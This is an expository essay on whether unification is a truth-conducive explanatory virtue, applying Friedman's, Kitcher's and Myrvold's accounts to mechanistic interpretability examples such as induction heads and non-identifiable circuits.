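# Unification as an explanatory virtue applied to neural network mechanisms

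## What it means to unify an account of a trained network

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that explains a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal computations. A researcher proposes an explanation of some behaviour, then alters the network's internals and checks whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Two explanations of the same network can both pass this test, even if one accounts for a dozen behaviours with a single operation and the other uses a separate operation for each. Most people would prefer the more compact explanation. Philosophers of science have long asked whether compactness is also a reason to think an explanation is true, but the question is fairly new as applied to neural networks.

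An explanatory virtue is a property that gives a reason to prefer one explanation to its rivals. A unifying explanation accounts for many phenomena with few patterns, an idea that the philosopher Philip Kitcher worked out in detail. The standard example is Newton's mechanics, which covers falling bodies, tides and planetary orbits with one set of laws. A virtue is truth-conducive if it makes an explanation more likely to be true, not just more convenient.

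*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites two teams that studied the same algorithmic task and proposed mechanisms that each looked valid but cannot both be correct. The paper argues that without agreed criteria for choosing between them, researchers must either suspend judgement or rely on taste.

### What a network computes and how training shapes it

A neural network is a function that multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through a fixed nonlinear function, and repeats these steps over many layers. The intermediate numbers are called activations. A language model is a network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next.

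Most current language models are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, describes a transformer as a stack of components that read from and write to a shared list of numbers, the residual stream, at each position in the text. Attention heads carry information from one position to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at a single position. Each component adds its output to the stream, so the stream at any layer equals the encoded input plus the outputs of all the components so far. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can ask how much one component contributed.

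Training sets the weights. A program feeds the model text and compares its predicted probabilities with the token that actually came next. The loss for that token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it: about 0.69 for a probability of one half, and about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and does so again and again. Many training runs also use weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero at each step. In its simplest form the quantity to minimise becomes

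average prediction loss + λ × (sum of the squared weights),

where λ is a small constant that the designers choose. A weight then stays large only if it lowers the prediction loss by enough to offset the penalty.

As Barez and colleagues put it, designers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Neither the prediction loss nor the weight decay term refers to rules, circuits or the reuse of parts. Two networks with identical outputs have identical prediction losses, even if one uses a general operation to copy every name and the other uses a separate operation for each name. Weight decay distinguishes them only if their weights differ in size.

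### Features, circuits and the induction head

Researchers need units larger than single numbers to describe the inside of a network. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space, often a direction, that predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects behaviour related to it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers sometimes use "feature" for a part of the model and sometimes for a property of the input, such as a curve in a picture. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content.

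A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that someone proposes as the mechanism of one behaviour. The mechanism is whatever in the network actually produces the behaviour, and the circuit, as part of an explanation, may describe it well or badly.

The best-known circuit contains the induction head, studied in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). The circuit completes repeated patterns. After A B ... A, it raises the probability of B. Suppose a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, and treat each name as one token. The circuit then raises the probability of "Lovelace" in two steps.

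1. An attention head in an early layer copies into each position some information about the token just before it. The position of "Lovelace" now carries the information that "Ada" preceded it.
2. At the second "Ada", an attention head in a later layer, the induction head proper, finds the position that "Ada" preceded and copies the token there. "Lovelace" becomes a more probable continuation.

One layer would not be enough. "Lovelace" and the second "Ada" start out with no information in common, so an earlier step has to link them (*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, 2025).

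Researchers test such an account by changing an internal activation or connection and observing the effect on the output. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the common procedure, activation patching, as three runs of the model. The first run uses the original text. The second uses a corrupted text, here one in which another name replaces the first "Ada Lovelace". In the third, the researcher repeats one of these runs but replaces one component's activation with its value from the other. If putting the original activation into the corrupted run restores "Lovelace", the component is sufficient, in that setting, to carry the information. If putting the corrupted activation into the original run destroys the prediction, the component is necessary. A cruder intervention, ablation, replaces a component's output with zero or its average value.

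An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it, and this one mechanism explains many predictions. The alternative explanation is a list of pairs learned from the training text, such as "Lovelace" after "Ada" and "Newton" after "Isaac". Repeated sequences of random tokens distinguish the two explanations, because a list of familiar pairs would not help there. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behavior on such sequences, where the heads still copy what followed the earlier occurrence.

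Language models predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones because they have more preceding text to use. Olsson and colleagues called this in-context learning. Their larger hypothesis was that induction heads, including those that match similar text and not only identical text, account for most of it in models of every size. They examined 34 transformers and ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. The evidence was causal for small models without MLPs but mainly correlational for large models. Part of their case for large models was that many measurements changed smoothly from small models to large ones, so "the simplest explanation is that mechanisms are the same".

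Three years later, in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads in 12 models with function-vector heads, whose activations encode the task that examples in a prompt demonstrate. They gave each model ten worked examples of a task and one new case to solve. When they ablated induction heads but spared the strongest function-vector heads, accuracy in models above a billion parameters fell only about as much as when they ablated random heads. Ablating function-vector heads did far more damage. Induction heads mattered more in all but the smaller models on the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, which is how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones. The term "in-context learning" had covered two abilities that depend largely on different heads. The two abilities are still partly linked, since many function-vector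 heads begin as induction heads during training.

### When several explanations pass every test

A better experiment helped settle that dispute, but in some cases the available tests may be unable to single out one explanation of a network. This problem is called non-identifiability. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) set out to measure it, using networks so small that they could list and check every candidate explanation.

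Their main example is a network that computes "exclusive or": it outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. They followed two strategies common in the field. In the first, a researcher looks for a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then interprets its parts, here as logical operations. They enumerated the circuits and found 85 that reproduced the behaviour without error. These had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, for a total of 45,543 explanations of one tiny network.

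The other strategy starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for parts of the network that correspond to its intermediate steps. Researchers test a proposed mapping by swapping activations between inputs and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms and found 159 mappings, spread across both, for which the predictions held every time. The tests therefore did not determine which algorithm was correct or where in the network it was implemented. Larger networks also had more acceptable explanations.

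With only four combinations of inputs, "exclusive or" may constrain explanations too little, but work on real language models suggests that the problem persists there in a milder form. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examined pre-trained models from three families on natural-language questions and tested every subset of the neuron groups in question. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Circuits that look different may not be rivals, however. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task and concluded that they differ in structure but do the same computation, whereas *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports circuits that are not interchangeable in function.

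All 45,543 explanations of the small network fit its behaviour perfectly, so fit cannot be a reason to choose one over another. Unification might be, but people use the word to mean several things.

### One account, one mechanism, many networks

An explanation of a trained network is unifying when one description covers many inputs or tasks. This differs from a shared mechanism, which is a part of the network itself that does the same computation in many cases. The opposite of a shared mechanism is a patchwork, a set of separate mechanisms that each handle a limited range of cases. Models trained separately by different people can also develop the same mechanism, which interpretability researchers call universality. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak form, in which models converge on the same algorithms but may encode them differently, from a strong form, in which the internal representations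 also converge. They find the weak form better supported.

A unified account can describe a network whose mechanisms are not unified. For example, the statement "the model copies what came earlier in the text" covers nonsense strings, ordinary prose and, if copying only the meaning counts, translation. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd et al., 2025) looked for the attention heads responsible in four language models of roughly seven to eight billion parameters and found two groups with little overlap. Token induction heads attend to the next token and copy it, as in the Ada example. Concept induction heads attend to the end of a multi-token word and carry the whole word's meaning forward.

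Feucht and colleagues then disabled each group in turn. In Llama-2-7b, disabling the token heads ruined the copying of nonsense but left translation working. Disabling the concept heads damaged translation and the production of synonyms and antonyms but left verbatim copying intact. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either intervention, since either route can copy them. Two of the other models behaved much the same way, but the results for Pythia-6.9b were less clear when the token heads were disabled. The short statement about copying is still accurate as a description of behaviour, but it is false as a claim that one set of heads does all the copying.

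Inferring the claim about heads from the description requires assuming that the network uses a shared mechanism for the cases an explanation groups together. This shared-structure assumption held for induction heads on random tokens, where the same heads copy whatever tokens appear, but it failed for copying in general.

The division into two routes appeared in several models, so a mechanism can recur across networks without being shared by all the cases within any of them. A shared mechanism also doesn't have to be a single component. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a small two-layer transformer to label images from examples, and several of the eight heads in its second layer became strong induction heads. The strongest head alone reached about 98% accuracy, as did the other seven without it. The heads duplicate one another's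 work instead of dividing the cases among themselves, so the network is redundant but not a patchwork.

### Useful, or likely to be true

The philosopher Peter Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, distinguishes the likeliest explanation, the one most probably correct, from the loveliest, the one that would give the most understanding if it were correct. The explanation that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power" is very likely but not at all lovely. Lipton lists unification among the features that make an explanation lovely, along with scope, precision, mechanism and simplicity. He proposes that scientists use loveliness as a guide to likeliness. That claim needs defending, and Lipton concedes that nobody has an uncontroversial analysis of unification.

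Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher who doubts that science needs to aim at more than agreement with what can be observed, divides virtues differently in *Glymour on Evidence and Explanation*. He calls a virtue confirmational if it makes a theory more likely to be true, and informational if it consists in the theory giving us more information. The two conflict because adding a claim to a theory makes it more informative but never more probable. "These heads copy the next token for the thousand pairs in the test" is at least as probable as "these heads copy the next token for any pair whatever", since the general claim includes the narrow one. The general claim is still much more useful. Van Fraassen notes that the principle applies only where one account contains the other. It does not rank accounts that contradict each other, as accounts of rival circuits often do.

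Nolan, in *The Dangers of Pragmatic Virtue*, calls a virtue merely pragmatic if it justifies choosing a theory for some practical purpose but gives no reason to think the theory true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "explanatory virtue" more strictly, only for reliable indicators of truth, and call anything else researchers prize an "explanatory value". They count unification as a virtue. In the wider sense that includes pragmatic virtues, unification is a virtue if it gives any good reason to prefer a theory, and it remains to be shown whether that reason has to do with truth.

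Some philosophers would judge an account by its usefulness rather than its truth. Williams and colleagues argue that a complex system need not have one correct division into parts, and that researchers should judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Méloux and colleagues likewise consider the possibility that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. By that standard, two incompatible circuits might both be acceptable.

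A mistaken belief about shared structure can lead to a wrong prediction. Someone who thought Llama-2-7b had a single copying mechanism would expect the model to stop copying once that mechanism was disabled. When Feucht and colleagues disabled 32 of its token induction heads and asked it to repeat a sentence, the model paraphrased the sentence. A related model, Llama-3-8b, rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression.

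## Friedman and Kitcher on explaining many facts with few patterns

Philosophers first developed the idea of unification to say what an explanation is, not to show that unified theories are likely to be true. The mid-twentieth-century debate started from the work of Carl Hempel. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes it, Hempel held that to explain a fact is to deduce it from true premises that include at least one law of nature. In his view, the deduction gives understanding because it shows that one should have expected the fact. But a falling barometer gives good reason to expect a storm without explaining it.

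### Friedman's count of brute facts

Michael Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, concluded from such cases that expecting something is different from understanding it. His main example of understanding was the kinetic theory of gases, which treats a gas as a collection of molecules that obey the laws of mechanics. The theory implies that gases approximately obey the Boyle–Charles law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature. Friedman argued that if the theory did no more than this, it would only replace one brute fact (a fact we accept without explanation) with another. But the same laws of mechanics also yield Graham's law, on how fast gases diffuse, and the amount of heat it takes to warm them, so one brute fact replaces three. The laws also cover planetary orbits and falling bodies, which reduces the number of brute facts further.

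On this view, understanding depends on how many facts in total we have to accept without explanation. The remaining facts may be as strange as those of quantum mechanics, as long as there are fewer of them. Friedman used this to answer an old complaint that science only replaces one mystery with another.

Counting facts is hard because anyone can join four laws with "and" and call the result one law. Friedman answered that the result still counts as four, because we can have good grounds for accepting each part without having good grounds for accepting the whole. He called a law atomic if it can't be split up in this way. On his account, a law explains its consequences only if it reduces the number of atomic laws needed to state them.

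Roche and Sober, in *Explanation = unification?*, revisit the flaw that Kitcher found in this definition in 1976. The definition implies that only atomic laws can explain. But the Boyle–Charles law and the first law of thermodynamics jointly explain how a gas behaves when it expands without exchanging heat, and the pair is not atomic because we have separate grounds for each law. Wesley Salmon (1990), in *Scientific Explanation*, doubted that any fundamental law is atomic. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, splits into three laws with separate evidence. Planetary orbits support the law for two huge bodies, falling apples support the law for a huge body and a small one, and a laboratory experiment supports the law for two small bodies.

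Roche and Sober repair Friedman's definition so that a pair of laws can explain something, by counting only deductions in which every term is needed. But they object that even the repaired definition makes explanation depend on the evidence someone happens to have. Suppose one scientist has tested two narrow laws separately and also has evidence for a general law that implies both, while a colleague has evidence only for the general law. On Friedman's definition, the general law explains the narrow laws for the first scientist but not for the colleague.

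### Kitcher's argument patterns

In *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989), Kitcher kept Friedman's aim but counted patterns of reasoning instead of facts. He argued that science increases understanding by showing how to derive descriptions of many phenomena with the same pattern. He built the notion of a pattern from simpler parts.

In a schematic sentence, letters replace some of the words, as in "Organisms with two copies of A develop P". Filling instructions state what may replace each letter, in this case the name of a gene variant for A and the name of a trait for P. A schematic argument is a sequence of schematic sentences. Its classification states which of them are premises, which follow from which, and by what rules. An argument pattern consists of a schematic argument, its filling instructions and its classification.

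One of Kitcher's examples is nineteenth-century chemistry's explanation of why a compound always contains two substances in the same proportion by weight.

1. There is a compound of X and Y with the formula XpYq.
2. The atomic weight of X is x, and the atomic weight of Y is y.
3. So the compound contains X and Y in the weight ratio px : qy.

The names of substances replace X and Y, whole numbers replace p and q, and atomic weights replace x and y. Lines 1 and 2 are premises, and line 3 follows from them. Water has two hydrogen atoms of weight 1 and one oxygen atom of weight 16, so the ratio of hydrogen to oxygen by weight is 2:16, or 1:8. Carbon dioxide has one carbon atom of weight 12 and two oxygen atoms, so the ratio of carbon to oxygen is 12:32, or 3:8.

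The stringency of a pattern is how hard it is for a derivation to fit it. One pattern is more stringent than another if its filling instructions allow fewer substitutions, or if it specifies steps that the other leaves open. Without a stringency requirement, unification would be easy, because any argument fits a loose enough pattern. But a pattern so strict that only one derivation fits it unifies nothing.

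Kitcher next asks which derivations count as explanations for people who accept a certain set of statements, K.

1. Consider only derivations whose premises all belong to K and whose steps are all valid. Any set of these derivations is a candidate way of organising K.
2. For each candidate, find a generating set, which is a set of argument patterns such that every derivation in the candidate fits one of them.
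3. Require the generating set to be complete. If it contains a pattern, the candidate must contain every acceptable derivation that fits the pattern. Someone who explains the orbit of Mars with a pattern can't then refuse to explain the orbit of Venus with it.
4. Choose the most unifying complete generating set for each candidate, and compare the candidates on that basis. The winning set of derivations is the explanatory store. A derivation is an acceptable explanation if it belongs to the store.

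Unifying power rises with the number of conclusions that the patterns generate and with the stringency of the patterns, and it falls with the number of patterns. Kitcher fixes no trade-off among these. He gives a rule only for clear cases, which in simplified form is that a set of patterns U unifies K better than a set U′ if

- U generates every conclusion that U′ generates;
- one can pair each pattern in U with a different pattern in U′ that is no more stringent; and
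- U has more conclusions, fewer patterns or at least one more stringent pattern.

If U has more conclusions but U′ has more stringent patterns, the rule does not rank them. Kitcher hoped that a third set would then combine the advantages of both, but admitted he did not know whether one always exists.

### The flagpole and its shadow

If the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon, a flagpole of height h casts a shadow of length h / tan θ on level ground. Deducing the shadow's length from the pole's height explains the length. One can also deduce the height from the shadow's length, but that deduction does not explain why the pole is that tall. Hempel's conditions do not distinguish the two deductions, since both are valid and both use the laws of optics.

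The obvious reason that a pole's height explains its shadow's length, and not the reverse, is that the pole causes the shadow. Kitcher wanted to get the same result without assuming anything about causes. We already explain the dimensions of things by how they originated and what has happened to them since. For example, a pole is ten metres high because someone designed it that way and nothing has bent or shortened it. The same pattern works for windows, mountains, organisms and stars. If we added a pattern that derives heights from shadows, we would be using one more pattern to reach conclusions we already had. If we replaced the old pattern with the shadow pattern, we could no longer derive the dimensions of anything that casts no shadow.

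A critic could reply that an object in the dark still has a disposition to cast a shadow of a certain length if someone lights it. Kitcher points out that, by the same reasoning, a transparent sheet of glass has a disposition to cast a shadow if someone coats it, and the lining of an embryo's gut has one if someone unrolls it. To cover all these cases, the pattern needs a predicate like "would cast a shadow if lit, or if coated, or if unrolled, or...". Kitcher rules out such predicates because the terms in a pattern must be projectable, meaning that what we find in some of the things they apply to gives us reason to expect it in the rest. We learn very little about unrolled embryos from experiments on flagpoles. Kitcher therefore counts the critic's proposal as several patterns.

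This solution depends on prior judgements about which terms are projectable. Kitcher takes these judgements from the language scientists already share, though he allows that they may revise it. Interpretability researchers have less to rely on, because they do not yet agree on what even a basic term like "feature" refers to.

### An argument pattern for the induction head

Kitcher did not write about neural networks, but his apparatus applies to the induction head. One argument pattern for it is as follows.

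1. Token A is at position i of text T, and token B is at position i + 1.
2. Token A is also at position j, the last position of T, and j is greater than i + 1.
3. Head E records at each position which token came just before.
4. At each position, head H attends to earlier positions where head E recorded the current token, and raises the probability of the tokens at those positions.
5. So at position j, head H raises the probability that the next token is B.

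A text replaces T, tokens replace A and B, and numbers replace i and j. The names of two heads replace E and H, and they must be the same two heads every time. Lines 1 to 4 are premises, and line 5 follows from them.

If each word and the full stop count as one token, then in the prompt "Ada Lovelace wrote notes. Ada", A is "Ada", B is "Lovelace", i is 1 and j is 6, and the conclusion is that head H raises the probability of "Lovelace". In the prompt "violin Tuesday gravel violin", A is "violin", B is "Tuesday", i is 1 and j is 4. The derivation works even if "violin Tuesday" never occurred in the training text.

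A catch-all pattern would cover far more cases.

1. The network contains components that raise the probability of token B when the network processes text T.
2. The network processes T.
3. So the network raises the probability of B.

With suitable choices of T and B, this pattern fits copying, arithmetic, grammar and everything else the network does. It is much less stringent than the induction pattern because it puts no constraint on what the components are or how they work. But it also generates many more conclusions, so Kitcher's rule for clear cases does not determine which of the two unifies better. Most people would say that only the induction pattern explains anything. Kitcher's criteria give that answer only if one decides that stringency matters more here than the number of conclusions.

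The shared-structure assumption enters through the filling instructions for E and H. If they name one pair of heads, every derivation that fits the pattern cites a shared mechanism, but if they allow a different pair for each prompt, the derivations might describe a patchwork of mechanisms. The version with one pair is more stringent, so by Kitcher's criteria it unifies better as long as it yields the same conclusions. It yields them only if researchers already accept lines 3 and 4 about that pair, and they accept such statements because of interventions. Kitcher's criteria rank ways of organising K but do not determine whether one pair of heads does all the copying.

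The requirement of projectability is more useful. By Kitcher's test, the token heads and concept heads that Feucht and colleagues found call for two patterns. Someone could define a "copying head" as either kind and cover both nonsense strings and translation with one pattern, but finding that token heads copy nonsense gives no reason to expect that concept heads do too.

### Unification that comes too easily

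In a 1981 paper, Kitcher noticed a serious problem with his account, the problem of spurious unification. Victor Gijsbers (2011) argues in *Explanation and determination* that Kitcher never solved it. Any argument pattern can be replaced with "α, therefore α", where the filling instructions allow only the original pattern's conclusions to replace α. In the chemical example, the new pattern would derive the fact that water contains hydrogen and oxygen in the ratio 1:8 from itself. The new pattern has the same conclusions as the old one and is at least as stringent, and replacing every pattern this way leaves the number of patterns unchanged. By Kitcher's criteria, then, every fact explains itself as well as anything else explains it.

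Kitcher proposed to disqualify any pattern that could be used to derive every sentence if one relaxed its filling instructions. Gijsbers objects that this excludes some good explanations. A rose may be red because John planted it and John plants only red roses, but the form of that argument ("α; if α then β; so β") fails the test. The test also allows some circular patterns. "α is bigger than the moon, therefore α is bigger than the moon" passes, because even with relaxed instructions it yields only claims that something is bigger than the moon.

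Gijsbers thinks a theory by Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert does better. They count the facts and hypotheses that a body of knowledge leaves underived, which is close to Friedman's original idea. Deriving an observation from something more basic increases unification, while adding a basic hypothesis reduces it. A hypothesis that accounts for only one observation reduces unification overall. Deriving a fact from itself doesn't increase unification, because the fact still counts as underived.

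A researcher could explain why a network predicts "Lovelace" after "Ada" by saying that the network has stored that pair, and do the same for a thousand other pairs. All these explanations fit one pattern, in which the network has stored the pair A–B, the text ends in A, and the network therefore raises the probability of B. Kitcher counts patterns rather than premises, so the number of stored pairs doesn't count against this explanation. By his criteria, the induction head is a better explanation only because it also covers pairs that are not on the list. Schurz and Lambert would count each stored pair as another basic hypothesis, whereas the induction head needs only lines 3 and 4.

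Eric Barnes raised another objection in 1992. Newton's laws work in both directions of time, so we can use the planets' positions and velocities today to derive where they will be in a century or where they were a century ago. If we replaced every derivation of a later state from an earlier one with a derivation of the earlier state from the later one, the new patterns would be as few and as stringent as the old ones. Kitcher's criteria would then give no reason to say that the past explains the future rather than the reverse.

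In Newtonian mechanics, a complete description of every particle would fix the past as well as the future, so a defender cannot dismiss the reversed derivations because they often fail in practice. They fail only when the description is rough, as when we try to work out a tower's height from its rubble. Kitcher does accept in general terms that if a deviant set of derivations unifies as well as ours, we were wrong to call it unexplanatory, but few people would accept that conclusion about the planets.

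Gijsbers concludes that unification is not sufficient for explanation. He argues that, besides its problem with the direction of time, unification fails to separate laws from accidental generalisations. If every member of a school board happens to be bald, one can deduce that a particular member is bald, but sitting on the board does not explain why.

He also argues that unification is not necessary, because a surprising event can have an even more surprising explanation. For example, a meteorite can explain why a house burned down, although meteorites hit houses much less often than houses catch fire. This is a problem for anyone who thinks an explanation must leave us with less to be puzzled by. Kitcher can reply that the derivation still fits a pattern we use for many other fires. Roche and Sober give an example that is harder to answer. A certain rose and a certain fire hydrant are both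 red, and the right explanation gives each a separate cause. Kitcher could say that each cause belongs to a wider pattern, one for roses and one for hydrants. Roche and Sober respond that roses might also be red for different reasons.

None of this settles whether unifying explanations are more likely to be true. Gijsbers thinks unification matters to explanation only as a reason for belief, and Roche and Sober likewise say it can guide belief without being what makes something an explanation. Someone could reject Kitcher's whole theory and still think a unifying account of a network is more likely to be true than its rivals.

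### Whether causes or explanations come first

Circuit researchers start from interventions and build an explanation from the causes they find. Kitcher instead treats explanation as prior to causation: "the 'because' of causation is always derivative from the 'because' of explanation". In his account, each of us learns about causes from our community rather than by comparing argument patterns ourselves. The community formed its view of causes over many generations by trying to unify what it knew.

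Kitcher argues that experiments cannot teach us about causes from scratch. Suppose two billiard balls collide on a transparent table with a lamp above it, so that their shadows on the floor meet as well. The collision changes the course of each ball, but we want to say that the meeting of the shadows does not change the course of either shadow. To test this, Salmon suggested lighting part of the floor from below so that one shadow disappears while the balls still collide. The other shadow changes course anyway. But if we tested it by keeping the balls apart, the shadows would not meet and neither would change course, which would make it look as if their meeting mattered. According to Kitcher, we choose the right experiment because we already know something about causes.

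Researchers who intervene on networks face a similar choice, since different forms of ablation and patching can give different results. But they start with much more causal knowledge than Kitcher's imagined beginners. The network's code specifies which numbers go into which calculation, so researchers know without a unified theory that an early layer affects a later one and not the reverse. They lack a good description of what all those calculations achieve together, and a preference for few patterns could matter when they look for one.

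Salmon had long defended the causal view, but in 1990 he proposed that the two approaches are compatible. In one of his examples, a helium balloon in an aeroplane moves forward as the plane accelerates for take-off. One explanation is that the rear wall of the cabin pushes on the air, making it denser at the back, so the light balloon moves towards the thinner air in front. The other explanation uses Einstein's principle that acceleration is equivalent to gravity. A helium balloon rises against gravity, so it also moves forward in an accelerating plane. Salmon thinks that both explanations are legitimate and that the better one depends on who is asking. Exposing mechanisms and unifying phenomena are separate virtues, and a theory can have one without the other. Quantum mechanics, he says, unifies a great deal but gives no causal mechanism for some correlations between distant particles.

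In the balloon example, both explanations are true of the same process. A general statement about copying and an account of the two groups of heads can likewise both be true. Salmon's proposal allows researchers to value both kinds of account, but it gives them no reason to infer a shared mechanism from a unified description.

### If the world is not unified

As described so far, Kitcher's theory specifies which explanations people should accept given their beliefs, not which explanations are correct. The philosopher David Lewis asked what happens if the world isn't unified. If many unrelated causes produce the phenomena, the most unified account might leave out some of those causes.

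Kitcher replies that there are no causal truths independent of our search for order, so he doesn't need evidence that the world happens to be unified. He imagines science continuing indefinitely and following rational principles, including the principle of unifying beliefs as far as possible. On his view, correct explanations are the ones in the explanatory store in the limit of this process, and true statements are the ones scientists accept in that limit. The final account can't leave out a real cause, because being a cause means having a place in that account.

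Kitcher thinks unification can justify a change of belief, but only if there are no strong arguments against the change. In the 1920s and 1930s, for example, the theory of continental drift had the potential to unify much of geology and biology, but most geologists rejected it because they thought they knew that continents could not move. Kitcher connects unification with truth by defining truth as what inquiry would arrive at if it followed his principles. Someone who thinks a statement can be true whether or not inquiry would ever arrive at it needs a different argument that unified accounts are probably true, perhaps one from probability theory.

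Kitcher's definition is hard to accept for a trained network, because disabling an attention head changes the output in the same way whatever explanation researchers prefer. However, Kitcher allows that the search for unity may fail, and that the final explanatory store might contain only a few patterns in one world and a great many in another. If training has produced a patchwork of mechanisms, the best account of the network may need a separate pattern for each part, and that account would still be the correct explanation by Kitcher's standard.

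## When covering many facts makes a hypothesis more probable

The argument from probability goes back to William Whewell, a nineteenth-century philosopher and historian of science. He noticed that scientists sometimes build a hypothesis to fit one class of facts and then find that it also explains a quite different class. He called this the consilience of inductions and took it as a sign that the hypothesis was true, because "no accident could give rise to such an extraordinary coincidence."

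His best-known example was Newton's law of gravitation. Wayne Myrvold's *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification* (2003) reconstructs part of Newton's reasoning. Suppose the sun pulls every planet with a force proportional to r^λ, where r is the distance from the sun and λ is an unknown number. Two different observations each determine λ.

- Kepler's third law relates the planets to one another: the time T that a planet takes to go round the sun is proportional to r^(3/2). The acceleration of a body in a circular orbit is proportional to r/T², which here equals r/r³, or 1/r². So λ is −2.
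- The other observation concerns each planet separately. The farthest point of its orbit from the sun hardly moves from one revolution to the next. Newton showed that if this point advances by p degrees per revolution in a nearly circular orbit, then λ = 1/(1 + p/360)² − 3. If p is 0, λ is −2. An advance of one degree would make it about −2.006.

If one power law governs all the planets, either observation is enough to predict the other. Without that hypothesis, neither observation would lead anyone to expect the other, and if each planet had its own force law, the agreement between them would be a coincidence.

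### Myrvold's measure

Myrvold turned this idea into a theorem within Bayesian reasoning, which represents degrees of belief as probabilities and updates them on new evidence. Let h be a hypothesis, and let A and B be two facts. Pr(A) is the probability of A given what we already knew, and Pr(A | h) is its probability if h is also true. Logarithms are to base 2, so the results are in bits, and each bit is a factor of two. The theorem uses three quantities.

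- The support that A gives h is S(h; A) = log [Pr(h | A) / Pr(h)]. It is positive if learning A makes h more probable.
- The information that A and B give about each other is I(A, B) = log [Pr(A and B) / (Pr(A) × Pr(B))]. It is zero if the facts are independent. I(A, B | h) is the same quantity with every probability calculated on the assumption that h is true.
- The degree to which h unifies A and B is U(A, B; h) = I(A, B | h) − I(A, B). In other words, it is how much more informative the facts become about each other if h is true.

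The theorem follows in four steps.

1. By Bayes's theorem, Pr(h | A and B) / Pr(h) = Pr(A and B | h) / Pr(A and B).
2. By the definition of I, the numerator on the right equals Pr(A | h) × Pr(B | h) × 2^I(A, B | h), and the denominator equals Pr(A) × Pr(B) × 2^I(A, B).
3. The right-hand side is therefore [Pr(A | h) / Pr(A)] × [Pr(B | h) / Pr(B)] × 2^U(A, B; h). By Bayes's theorem again, the first two factors equal Pr(h | A) / Pr(h) and Pr(h | B) / Pr(h).
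4. Taking logarithms gives S(h; A and B) = S(h; A) + S(h; B) + U(A, B; h).

The support from both facts together is thus the sum of the support from each fact alone, plus the degree of unification. For more than two facts, I becomes the logarithm of the ratio of their joint probability to the product of their separate probabilities, and the same result holds.

Myrvold's theorem holds whatever probabilities someone starts with. The extra support comes from ordinary updating on evidence, so Myrvold doesn't need the kind of belief about the world that earlier defenders of unified theories often relied on. A character in Galileo's dialogue, for example, appeals to the general agreement that nature does not use many things where a few would do.

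### Five lamps and one switch

Suppose five lamps are all on. One hypothesis is that a single hidden switch controls all five, and that this switch had an equal chance of being set to on or off. The rival hypothesis is that each lamp has its own switch, set by a separate toss of a fair coin.

Each lamp had a probability of 1/2 of being on under either hypothesis, so no single lamp favours either one. The probability that all five were on is 1/2 if there is one switch, but only (1/2)^5 = 1/32 if there are five. The evidence therefore favours the single switch by a factor of 16, or 4 bits. All 4 bits come from I, the information that the lamps give about one another, which is log₂[(1/2) / (1/32)] = 4 given one switch and 0 given five.

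Someone who first thought the two hypotheses equally probable should now give the single switch a probability of 16/17, or about 94%. If they first thought the single switch 16 times less probable than its rival, they should now consider the two equally probable.

U for one hypothesis depends on which other hypotheses might be true. If the two hypotheses are equally probable at the start and there are no others, U is about 0.91 bits for the single switch and −3.09 bits for the separate switches. The difference is 4 bits whatever the starting probabilities.

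### Copernicus without counting circles

Friedman measured unification by counting facts and Kitcher by counting patterns, but counting did not help much in choosing between Copernicus's system, with the sun at the centre, and Ptolemy's, with the earth near the centre. The historian Thomas Kuhn observed that each system used more than thirty circles and that the two were about equally accurate. He concluded that the first astronomers to choose between them could only follow their taste. Myrvold thinks this conclusion was premature.

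Mars normally drifts in one direction against the stars, but every 2.14 years it temporarily reverses. In a sun-centred system, this happens when the earth overtakes Mars. The earth goes round the sun once a year and Mars once every 1.88 years, so the earth gains a full lap every 1 / (1 − 1/1.88) = 2.14 years. Mars's orbital period thus determines the time between reversals. In the simplest earth-centred system, Mars moves round a small circle whose centre moves round the earth, and the two motions can have any periods. The sun-centred hypothesis therefore gains a large unification term from these two periods, and more from the other planets.

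Ptolemy knew about the pattern and built it into his system by tying each planet's motion to the sun's. This stronger version makes the two numbers as informative about each other as the sun-centred hypothesis does, so it gains as much from the evidence. But it is the simple earth-centred hypothesis plus an extra claim that nobody had reason to expect, so it should start out much less probable than the simple one. Someone who at first finds the simple earth-centred and sun-centred hypotheses about equally probable should end up favouring the sun-centred one.

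In 1994, Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober gave a different reason to prefer unified theories. A theory with many adjustable parameters tends to fit the errors in the data as well as the real pattern, so it predicts new data badly. On their account, the advantage of a unified theory shrinks as measurements become more precise or numerous. Myrvold's unification term doesn't depend on errors in the data, so it remains even with perfect measurements.

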